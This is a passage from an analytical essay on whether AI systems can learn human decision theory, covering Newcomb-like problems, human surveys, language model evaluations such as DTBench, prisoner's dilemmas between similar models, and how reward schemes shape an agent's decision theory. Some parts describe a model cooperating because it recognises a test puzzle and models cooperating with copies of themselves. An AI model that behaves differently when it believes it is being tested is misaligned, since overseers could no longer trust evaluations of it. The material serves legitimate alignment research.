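De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that many human values serve more basic ones, so a learner that knows some of a person's values and beliefs can infer others that the person's behaviour has never shown. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it. An AI could work this out from his concern for his health.

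He proposes a formula for these inferences, in which the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. For simplicity, he first writes it with ordinary conditional probabilities. He then recommends replacing them with Pearl's "do" and with the probabilities of statements about what would happen if the outcome came about, so that only causal effects count.

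The two versions assign different values to taking only the opaque box, just as EDT and CDT do. A learner that used the causal version and saw her take only that box would have to infer that she gives the act an intrinsic value of more than $1,000, and so would reach the same false conclusion that she likes leaving clear boxes behind. De Font-Reaulx's method can extend a person's known values to new situations, but his formula already assumes either causal or evidential reasoning.

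### Checking the answer

Developers can test a model of human behaviour by comparing its predictions with what people do. They cannot test an inferred reward function this way, because every pair of planner and reward function that fits the same policy makes the same predictions. In their experiment, Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids and tested how well each method predicted an optimal agent's moves. The method that learned the planner was right 72.4% of the time when it did not start from an optimal planner and 63.6% when it did. Yet the more accurate version inferred the worst rewards, which were almost worthless.

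A more hopeful view is that understanding a person's values is a scientific problem like any other. If people met a cooperative alien species with unfamiliar biases, thousands of researchers working for generations would probably work out what the aliens wanted. An AI might do the same research much faster. But the researchers would bring their own sense of what counts as a goal or a mistake, and designers would have to give the AI something equivalent. The analogy also requires a definite set of values to discover, whereas people's preferences may conflict or depend on how they reflect.

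Looking inside the person or machine that makes a choice could supply evidence that behaviour doesn't. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to attract Bob by letting him win. Calling serves the first aim if she has judged from the cards that she will probably win, and the second if she has judged from Bob's confident manner that he will. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but someone who could read her algorithm would see which estimate she used. Likewise, a one-boxer's reasoning might show whether she treated her choice as evidence or simply liked leaving the clear box. Someone reading the algorithm would still have to know what its parts represent, since a quantity labelled "card estimate" might measure something else.

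### What behaviour could reveal

With suitable assumptions, a learner could infer several parts of a person's decision procedure. For each part, it would need to see particular kinds of choice:

| Part of the procedure | Revealing choices | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential reasoning | Newcomb's problem with various prizes and predictors | She believes the description of the problem and values money as she does in coin bets |
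| Judging acts or whole policies | Transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging | She trusts the predictor and cares only about the world she is in |
| Attitude to risk | Gambles at many different odds and stakes | She does not dislike exposure to risk for its own sake |
| Impatience, overconfidence and similar biases | Many similar tasks | She plans in the same way throughout, and she is close to optimal or some of her rewards are known |

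All of these inferences also assume that she isn't systematically acting against her own values. People make that assumption about one another all the time, and it seems safe to build into an AI. The assumptions about Newcomb-like choices are harder to satisfy, partly because few people have faced a reliable predictor, let alone a series of them.

Even if the learner establishes that someone one-boxes because she treats her choice as evidence, it still has to decide whether to copy her reasoning or correct it. A planner contains both habits that people would defend and habits they would like to lose, and both kinds produce behaviour in the same way. An AI acting for her should take one box if she would endorse EDT after reflection, and both boxes if she would come to see her one-boxing as superstition. The AI could ask her which she prefers, but her answer might depend on whether she last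 heard the argument for one box or for two.

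## What people and language models do in Newcomb-like problems

An AI that tried to learn people's decision theory from surveys would find them almost evenly divided over Newcomb's problem. In psychology experiments, people seem to treat their own choices as causes in some situations and as evidence in others. Language models have already learned from a great deal of human writing, and researchers have recently tested what these models say about Newcomb-like problems and how they play games against similar models.

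### Surveys of philosophers and the public

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, one of which was whether to take one box or two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong, gives the answers for philosophers in general and for decision theorists, leaving out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough:

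| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Most of the remaining philosophers gave some other answer, such as that they were undecided. Among those who picked a side, about 44% of philosophers took one box, compared with 22% of decision theorists. Studying the arguments may lead people to two-box, or people who already favour CDT may be more likely to become decision theorists. We can't distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at one time.

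Outside philosophy departments, the split is closer to even. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), another LessWrong post, mentions a review led by Oesterheld of many polls, in which the larger polls came out near 50:50 with a slight edge for one-boxing. Nozick had found a similar split among his friends and students. Almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they disagreed about what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

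In the PhilPapers survey, respondents' ethical and political views only weakly predict which boxes they take. If values settled which decision theory a person used, those views might predict the choice better. A comment on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 17 groups of respondents in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. Communitarians in political philosophy favored one-boxing by 84 to 67, and virtue ethicists by 112 to 100, so only about 53% of the virtue ethicists who chose a side were one-boxers. The commenter picked these groups out of the answers to all the other questions, so some of them may be on the list by chance.

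### Choosing an act because it is a good sign

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people actually choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not help cause it, whereas surveys about Newcomb's problem record what people say they would do. In one experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after physical exercise. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the researchers said they were studying athletics and led the students to believe that how long they could stand the cold revealed how healthy they were. The students tended to change their times in whichever direction they thought indicated good health, though keeping an arm in cold water does not make anyone healthier.

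The experiment has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. The students believed that a hidden condition affected both their endurance and their future health, and they acted as the simple form of EDT recommends. The "voter's illusion" in the paper's title is the same reasoning applied to voting.

Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, found that people reason more as CDT recommends. In the first two of their four experiments, participants chose according to causal structure. Suppose people who do crosswords live longer. That is a reason to take up crosswords if they keep the brain healthy, but not if a calm temperament leads people both to enjoy crosswords and to live longer. Hagmayer and Sloman conclude that people think of their own choice as an intervention, which is how CDT treats it.

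Vagueness may explain why the two sets of results differ. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) proposed that people can deceive themselves about what their acts reveal only when the situation is vague enough for them to see an act as either something they chose or something they merely observed. They tested this in four dot-tracking experiments. Someone with an arm in cold water can easily think of the moment she gives up as a fact about her body, but it is much harder to think of picking up a box that way.

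These findings make the cold-water students poor evidence for EDT. If they were deceiving themselves, they might be embarrassed to discover it, and an AI that copied their reasoning would be copying something they would reject. In contrast, a philosopher who one-boxes and defends EDT in print does so knowing that her choice doesn't fill the box.

### Choosing before the other move is known

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) report that many participants in a prisoner's dilemma competed when they knew what their opponent had done, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which someone who would prefer an act whichever way an event turned out should also prefer it before learning the outcome.

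Shafir and Tversky think people in this position fail to consider each possibility in turn. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* adds that a person can have a good reason to accept an option whatever happens, but a different reason in each case. For example, someone who would book a holiday either way, to celebrate getting a job or to console himself for not getting it, might put off booking until he hears the result because neither reason applies yet. Shafir and Tversky interpret Newcomb's problem similarly. A person might take both boxes if she could see inside the opaque box, whether it was full or empty, but take only that box while it is closed.

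But an evidential decision theorist facing a sufficiently similar opponent would show the same pattern that Shafir and Tversky attribute to incomplete reasoning. While she doesn't know her opponent's move, her own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too, so she cooperates. Once she knows the move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she competes.

An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by letting a coin decide the opponent's move. An evidential decision theorist would then compete, because her choice is no evidence about how the coin lands. Someone who cooperated because she hadn't thought through the opponent's possible moves might still cooperate. The experimenter could also take participants through both moves and ask whether they wanted to change their choice. An AI trying to learn people's considered views would need their answers, which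 a record of their choices doesn't contain.

The PhilPapers survey can't show whether individuals are consistent across Newcomb-like problems, because it included only one. Stakes might also affect people's answers, as in the cases with cures and chewing gum that MacAskill and colleagues describe. Brian Tomasik, in a comment quoted in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, suggested a poll that replaces the possible million dollars with $1,001. He thought people who are unsure between the theories would then have more to lose by leaving the $1,000 behind.

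The results of such a poll would need careful interpretation. If the predictor is right with probability p, an evidential decision theorist expects

- One-boxing: p × $1,001
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001

and she takes one box only when p is above about 99.95%. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, she would switch to taking both boxes without changing her theory. The poll would reveal hedging between theories only if it specified an almost perfect predictor.

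### What disagreement means for the proposal

Those who want an AI to use the decision theory people would endorse have to say what it should do when people disagree. Following the majority in each problem could leave the AI with no decision theory at all. Suppose Ann uses CDT, Ben uses EDT and Cara uses the updateless version of CDT, and each applies it without mistakes:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
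|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Ben | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Cara | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Majority | one-box | two-box | defect |

Each person is consistent, but the majority's answers don't match any of their theories or functional decision theory. An AI that copied the majority's answers would have no principle to apply in a fourth problem. Copying the proportions would be no better, because an AI that one-boxed half the time because half of people do would follow neither CDT nor EDT, both of which favour a definite choice here.

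An individual's choice can also be a mistake by her own standards. She may one-box because she misread the problem and thinks the predictor fills the box after she chooses, or two-box because she overlooked the predictor's record. In either case, she would not want an AI to treat the choice as her considered view about rationality.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that Bostrom and Christiano both appeal to what people would conclude after long reflection, not to their raw choices. A survey taken today or an experiment on hurried undergraduates doesn't measure those conclusions. Most people at first give the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show, but that is no reason to build an AI that makes the same mistake.

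The reply deals with averages and mistakes, but it assumes that reflection would lead people to agree. Playing the Monty Hall game repeatedly shows doubters that switching wins more often, but playing Newcomb's game repeatedly would only show that one-boxers end up richer, which two-boxers already accept. Decision theorists have thought about the problem more than almost anyone, and a fifth of them still take one box. Their reflection is far from ideal, so their disagreement doesn't prove that people would still disagree after ideal reflection, but it gives little reason to expect agreement soon.

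If people still disagreed after reflection, the AI's choice would depend on the rule its designers gave it for handling that disagreement. Suppose it used the decision theorists' answers as its credences, 21% for EDT and 73% for CDT. It would take both boxes if it followed the most probable theory, but only one if it averaged the theories' expected payoffs, weighted by credence, because the difference in payoff between the two options is much larger under EDT.

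An AI that acts for one person at a time could avoid part of this difficulty by using the theory that person would endorse. Ann's assistant would take both boxes, and Ben's would take only one. That wouldn't help with decisions an AI makes on behalf of everyone, such as whether its copies should cooperate while running a power grid.

### What language models know and what they favour

Language models learn largely from human text, which includes the debate between one-boxers and two-boxers. Their answers show what one kind of learner has taken from human evidence, but they aren't a survey of human opinion, because developers train the models further after this initial training.

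In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions, now known as DTBench, to measure separately how well a model understands Newcomb-like problems and which decision theory it favours. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test competence and have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. One might ask, for example, what CDT recommends to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. The other 130 test attitudes, for example by asking whether to one-box, and have no correct answer.

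In the original study, models with better scores on the competence questions or on general tests of ability were more likely to favour one-boxing. Those models date from 2024, but the pattern has persisted in newer ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which again linked greater capability to attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests.

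The competence questions have become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. The index includes these questions but leaves out the ones on attitudes, because a model can know what both theories recommend and prefer either one without being right or wrong.

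More competent models are more likely to one-box, but among philosophers, the experts are more likely to two-box. Expertise therefore can't be leading both groups to the truth, and the correlation in models may not be evidence that one-boxing is correct. The models may have absorbed the views of online communities that write a lot about decision theory and mostly favour one-boxing. More capable models may also be better at acting on an inclination that weaker models share, without having better grounds for it.

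Informal tests found more agreement among models than surveys find among people. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked the leading models of 2025 whether they would one-box or two-box, and all chose one box. The LessWrong post of early 2026 repeated the question with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and got the same result. The post describes its test as exploratory rather than rigorous, and warns that asking the models for their "personal" answers may have influenced the responses.

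The author then tried Tomasik's version, which replaces the million dollars with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, four other models still took one, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. DeepSeek assumed a 99% accurate predictor and calculated expected winnings of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both. It was therefore right to switch by the standard of EDT, although the author suggests that a model which switches wasn't reasoning from principle. Grok 4 calculated the same figures but still took one box, which is harder to reconcile with EDT.

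In the smoking lesion problem, all the models that answered chose to smoke. Choosing one box and also smoking fits functional decision theory better than the simple form of EDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, two newer models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory as their preferred theory 100 times out of 100.

### Games against similar players

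Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They collected ten answers from each model at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Response to a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, and always cooperates from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
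| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80%, in 70% of answers, then falls to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first row behave roughly as an evidential decision theorist would. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let b be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Many models assumed that a player who didn't match them would simply defect. On that assumption cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when b is above one half. A few answers assumed that a player who didn't match would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth

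b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

and cooperation is better only when b is above three quarters. A causal decision theorist would defect whatever the value of b.

Kundu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. They used another model to search this text for 17 kinds of justification defined in advance. The players nearly always referred to their own payoff and rarely to the total payoff of both. As similarity rose, they increasingly argued that players who reason alike will choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the models still pursued their own payoff and cooperated because they increasingly expected the other player to choose as they did, not because they had started to care about that player.

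Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding by Burger and colleagues (2004) that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. An evidential decision theorist should ignore a coincidence that is no evidence of how the other player will choose.

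Other results suggest that the models were calculating as well as responding to the word "similar". They adapted fairly predictably when the payoffs changed, and matched the researchers' mathematical model more closely when they reasoned for longer. But some models cooperated much less when the same information was phrased in terms of how different the players were.

Kundu and colleagues then had five of the models play each other with similarity scores based on their real answers to other tests. When the researchers calculated the scores from answers to a very hard exam, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. When the models judged how similar they were by reading each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62% of the possible gains from cooperation. An AI could therefore apply EDT correctly and still cooperate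 with the wrong partners, because it overestimates how similar they are to it.

### What a stated answer can show

Competence questions test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends. Attitude questions are meant to show which theory it favours, but the answers are harder to interpret because the model may have other reasons for them. One DTBench question asks whether an AI assistant must warn Alice when it notices that her program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 said no in all four attempts, which counts as the CDT answer, though someone who favours EDT might also see no duty to warn her. Cooper calls such questions "confounded" and excludes them when working out which theory Opus 4.7 favours.

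That left 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. A preference for functional decision theory could explain only a few of them, since Cooper thinks the two theories give the same answer to 13. In one of those 13, a variant of the smoking lesion, both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking once the agent knows her own desires, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. A model may lean towards a family of decision theories without consistently following any one of them.

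A model's stated views may also change with the wording of the question. The post on Kimi describes training Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with rewards that favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. It agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational in none of 20 attempts before the training and in 18 of 20 after. Yet when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after. Most LessWrong users recommend cooperating, so the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. The mention of LessWrong seems to have led Kimi back to arguments that it otherwise no longer accepted.

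Even a model's choice in a game may not show how it would choose elsewhere. In one example from before the training had taken effect, Kimi wavered between defecting, because defection yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and cooperating, because its copy would reason identically. It eventually cooperated, but while reasoning it remarked that such puzzles are often designed to elicit cooperation between copies. A model that cooperates because it recognises the puzzle might defect against its copy in ordinary work.

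A more informative test would hide the dilemma inside a normal task. For example, two copies of an AI agent might share a limited supply of computing power, and each could finish its own job sooner by slowing the other down. Researchers could change the payoffs, or replace one copy with an unrelated program, and see whether the agent's choices changed as EDT or CDT predicts. If the agent shared equally with the unrelated program, it might simply have learned a general habit of sharing.

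## How scoring outcomes, actions or policies shapes the decision theory an AI follows

Kimi K2.6 moved towards CDT after training with rewards that favoured defection against its copies. Rewards can also shape an AI's decision theory when nobody intends it. For example, one company might train a trading program on the profits from its trades, while another trains one on grades that an expert gives each trade before the results come in. The two programs could learn to choose differently in Newcomb's problem, even if both companies want the same thing from them.

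### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld analyses this possibility with a model of an approval-directed agent, an AI that tries to maximise the score it receives from an overseer. After the agent acts, the overseer estimates how much utility the act achieved and gives that estimate as the score. The overseer can be a person or a program attached to the AI. Oesterheld intends this as a model of reinforcement learning, where the reward function is the overseer. He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, sees the agent's act a, and may also make an observation o of the world.

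The overseer can calculate the score R in two ways:

- By EDT: R = E[U | a, o]
- By CDT: R = E[U | do(a), o]

The agent can also predict its score in two ways, E[R | a] and E[R | do(a)]. A system with a single utility function can therefore contain two decision theories, one in the overseer and one in the agent, and these may conflict.

An overseer who is a causal decision theorist agrees that an agent that has taken both boxes probably received only $1,000, so she accepts EDT's formula as the best estimate of what the agent achieved. She objects only to choosing by that formula. But the agent will choose by whatever scores she gives, so honest estimates could teach it to one-box. She has to either give scores she believes are inaccurate or accept an agent that, in her view, chooses badly.

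### When the overseer counts the money

In Oesterheld's first version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, the boxes hold the usual sums, and the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. Once it has seen that amount, the overseer learns nothing more about the payoff from knowing which boxes the agent took, so both of its formulas give that amount as the score.

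The agent predicts this score by averaging over the sums the overseer might count:

- An agent that uses EDT: E[R | a] = Σ P(o | a) × E[U | o] = E[U | a]
- An agent that uses CDT: E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) × E[U | o] = E[U | do(a)]

The last step in each line uses the law of total expectation, under which your estimate today must equal the average of the estimates you expect to make after learning more. Maximising the score therefore means maximising utility according to the agent's own decision theory, so the overseer's opinion about Newcomb's problem doesn't affect the agent's choice. An EDT agent expects a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. A CDT agent expects two-boxing to score 1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so it takes both.

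### When the overseer sees only the act

In the second version, someone secretly invests the money in things the overseer values, so the overseer never sees the payoff and has to estimate it from the agent's act. An overseer that uses EDT awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. An overseer that uses CDT and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty awards 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. It doesn't revise its view of the box after seeing what the agent took.

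As far as its score is concerned, the agent no longer faces a Newcomb-like problem. Its act causes the score, and the contents of the box don't affect it. E[R | a] and E[R | do(a)] are therefore equal, and an agent of either type simply picks the act that the overseer scores higher. With an overseer that uses EDT, even an agent that uses CDT takes one box. With an overseer that uses CDT, even an agent that uses EDT takes both. (This assumes that the overseer has no private information, such as a glimpse of the forecast, that is correlated with the act.)

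Oesterheld works through all eight combinations:

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory the agent's behaviour fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| The payoff | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| The payoff | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| The payoff | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| Only the act | CDT | EDT | EDT |
| Only the act | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| Only the act | EDT | EDT | EDT |
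| Only the act | EDT | CDT | CDT |

The second version can arise without anything as contrived as a secret investment. An AI's choices may be correlated with those of similar agents in distant parts of the universe, whose actions no overseer will ever observe. The overseer then has to base the score on what it infers from the AI's act about what those agents did.

### What a human overseer can pass on

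An overseer who wants an AI to follow her own judgement about Newcomb-like problems can score its actions before she sees the results. If she scores results instead, the AI learns how much she values a million dollars but not how she would choose. Christiano suggested that the overseer's decision theory determines the AI's choices when she looks only at the action, and Oesterheld later proved it. Christiano's U′, which assigns values to actions, also relies on the overseer judging actions without seeing their results.

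Oesterheld points out that scoring an act before observing the world makes the score less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. For example, an overseer who grades a delivery route before the van leaves can't mark it down for a traffic jam she didn't foresee. The AI would learn to choose routes that look good to her, including those that look good only because she is wrong about the traffic.

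An overseer could also combine the two methods, and Oesterheld advises designers who do this to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory. Suppose instead that the agent uses CDT and the overseer uses EDT, with the usual payoffs. The overseer counts the money in a random share m of rounds and scores only the act in the rest. The agent expects two-boxing to score 1,000 more than one-boxing when the money is counted and 799,000 less when only the act is scored, so it takes one box unless m is above 99.875%. If the two theories are swapped, the agent takes one box whenever m is above 0.125%. In both cases the agent takes one box for most values of m, because EDT gives a much larger difference in expected payoff between the two choices than CDT does.

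The model covers a single decision, though that decision may be the choice of a policy. Oesterheld assumes the agent has already formed its beliefs about the world, and he considers only CDT and EDT. Because his proofs use the law of total expectation, they don't apply to theories that depart from expected utility, such as Buchak's. His causal diagrams also leave out the connection between copies of a program that reason identically, though he expects similar results there. He leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

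### Repeating what worked

Many of these algorithms learn which acts tend to precede high rewards and then repeat them, a rule that psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent that follows this rule through a series of similar Newcomb-like problems learns to choose as EDT recommends. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about whichever act the agent performs, the agent's average winnings from each act will approach the expected utility that EDT assigns to it. An agent that compares these averages therefore takes one box, even if it has no concept of causation or evidence.

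*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes early experiments in which basic reinforcement learning agents faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and learned to choose the acts with the highest expected utility. The paper concludes that the agents' decisions depend most on what designers reward and how they reward it.

The rule can mislead an agent that learns from the records of others. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a card game in which a player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever she does next. A player who opens with a diamond is sure to win if she plays the later rounds correctly, but most players do not. If only 30% of those who open with a diamond win, hearts have the better record. An AI that picks its opening from these records chooses a heart, even though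 it would have won with a diamond by playing the later rounds perfectly. An AI trained on human choices could make the same mistake in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knew people well but knew little about the AI.

### When the predictor knows only the odds

Repeating what worked can also lead to two-boxing, depending on what the predictor can foresee. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments whose rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may choose at random, and the predictor knows the probabilities but not which choice the agent will make. They consider this realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

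They focus on value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward that follows each act. Such a learner usually takes the act with the highest estimate but occasionally tries others. The clear box holds 5, and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. One-boxing then earns 10x on average, two-boxing earns 10x + 5, and the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5x:

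| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that takes one box 90% of the time finds that two-boxing earns 5 more on average, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers the average payoff of both choices but leaves two-boxing 5 ahead. If the learner keeps experimenting, the only policy it can settle on is always taking both boxes, which earns half as much as always taking one.

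The same kind of learner one-boxes if the predictor is right 90% of the time about the act itself, and Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the predictor can't foresee the learner's random choices, the learner is in effect running the randomised trial that measures the quantities CDT compares. If the predictor can foresee each choice, the learner's records give it the quantities EDT compares. Two AIs with the same learning algorithm and the same reward for money could therefore act as if they followed different decision theories because they had faced different predictors.

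The paper's main practical example is a self-driving car. Engineers could let a few cars alternate at random between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower trips. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and other drivers know they are careful, those drivers may cut them off more often. Careful driving would then be slower and less safe than the trial suggested. Drivers have reportedly begun to bully cautious self-driving cars in this way.

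### Where these learners can settle

Bell and colleagues describe the policies on which a value-based learner can settle with a concept from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy. In symbols, π selects an act a in situation s with positive probability only if a maximises

q_π(a | s)

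which is the expected reward for taking a in s when the environment responds to π. They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate, it increasingly takes the acts with the highest estimates, and its policy settles down, then that policy is ratifiable. Otherwise the learner would eventually notice a better act and switch to it. In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes is ratifiable.

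The proof assumes that the learner never stops trying any of the acts. If it does stop, it only has to be indifferent between the acts it still takes. A learner that always takes one box meets this weaker condition, because it has nothing to compare one-boxing with. It could keep one-boxing if it stopped experimenting early enough, so a setting that designers chose for technical reasons could determine how an AI behaves in Newcomb's problem.

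Sometimes the best policy is also ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be. If he knows only how likely you are to choose each city, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives you an even chance of surviving. That policy is the only ratifiable one.

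Some learners still can't choose between the cities with even odds. One common type takes the act with the highest estimated reward except on a small and shrinking share of occasions, when it experiments. Which act that is keeps changing, and as the learner experiments less, Death finds it almost every time. Another common type gives each act a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward, so it can randomise between the cities. Bell and colleagues tested this type in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy as long as it became more decisive slowly enough.

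In other problems, even this type of learner may never settle. Bell and colleagues construct one with three options in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often. When the learner gets close to this policy, its estimates push it away again, and Bell and colleagues prove that it almost surely never settles. They suspect the same is true of a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner and a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper begins to look best. In simulations, one type of learner moved from one favourite move to another and stayed with each for longer and longer.

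Bell and colleagues think that most real situations depend only partly on an agent's policy. Value-based learners don't always find the best policy in Newcomb-like environments, but in some of these environments a correctly set up learner reaches the best policy or at least a reasonable one. Bell and colleagues didn't study policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's probabilities directly and are common in the training of language models. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the simplest of these methods would probably also move the agent towards two-boxing. Such methods make an act more likely if it earns more than the agent's current average, and two-boxing does so whenever the agent has any chance of one-boxing.

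### Learning the value of whole policies

A learner could avoid this drift by comparing policies instead of acts. In the table above, it would compare the figures in the last column and always take one box. According to Bell and colleagues, most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, including Oesterheld's, assigned values to whatever the agent chooses, such as an entire policy. Such learners come to choose as EDT recommends. Other researchers have trained networks to predict an agent's expected utility from its policy. This would avoid the problem in principle, but Bell and colleagues say it is unclear how practical it would be.

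Policies also matter when both boxes are transparent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that a conventional value-based learner judges each situation only by the rewards available from then on. When it sees that the second box is full, it learns that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. The value it assigns to that situation doesn't account for how its willingness to take both makes full boxes rarer. To choose as an updateless agent would, it would also have to count rewards from before it saw the boxes. Designers who want that behaviour therefore have to change which rewards the learner counts when it values a choice, even if the rewards themselves are correct.

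Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that evaluates policies in a different way. It follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose environment is too complicated for them to represent exactly, for instance because it contains other agents that predict them. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and averages. The infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst of them:

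value of a policy = the lowest expected reward under any admissible hypothesis

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value. When it observes something that rules out a possible history, it keeps counting the reward it expected there as a fixed amount, so its later judgements stay consistent with those it made at the start.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperformed agents that follow classical decision theories. They describe it as a proof of concept, and it handles only simple problems with a limited number of outcomes. Its designers also specified how it evaluates policies, so the result doesn't show that an agent could learn to evaluate them this way from rewards. The method is also extremely cautious. If a project would earn 100 under one hypothesis and 10 under another, and the agent has no probabilities for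 them, it prefers a guaranteed 20. Many people would take the project, and an AI acting for them would need a reason to be so pessimistic.

### Choosing the policy a person would want

Demski, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *Policy Alignment* that an AI could know a person's utility function exactly and still fail to do what she wants. A value learner combines her utilities with its own beliefs. Demski proposes an AI that also uses her beliefs. Let P_AI be the AI's probabilities, P_H the human's probabilities, U_H her utilities, and s a complete state of the world. When the AI has evidence e, it could choose the act a with the highest value of either sum:

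- Value learning: Σ P_AI(s | the AI does a on evidence e) × U_H(s)
- Policy alignment: Σ P_H(s | the AI does a on evidence e) × U_H(s)

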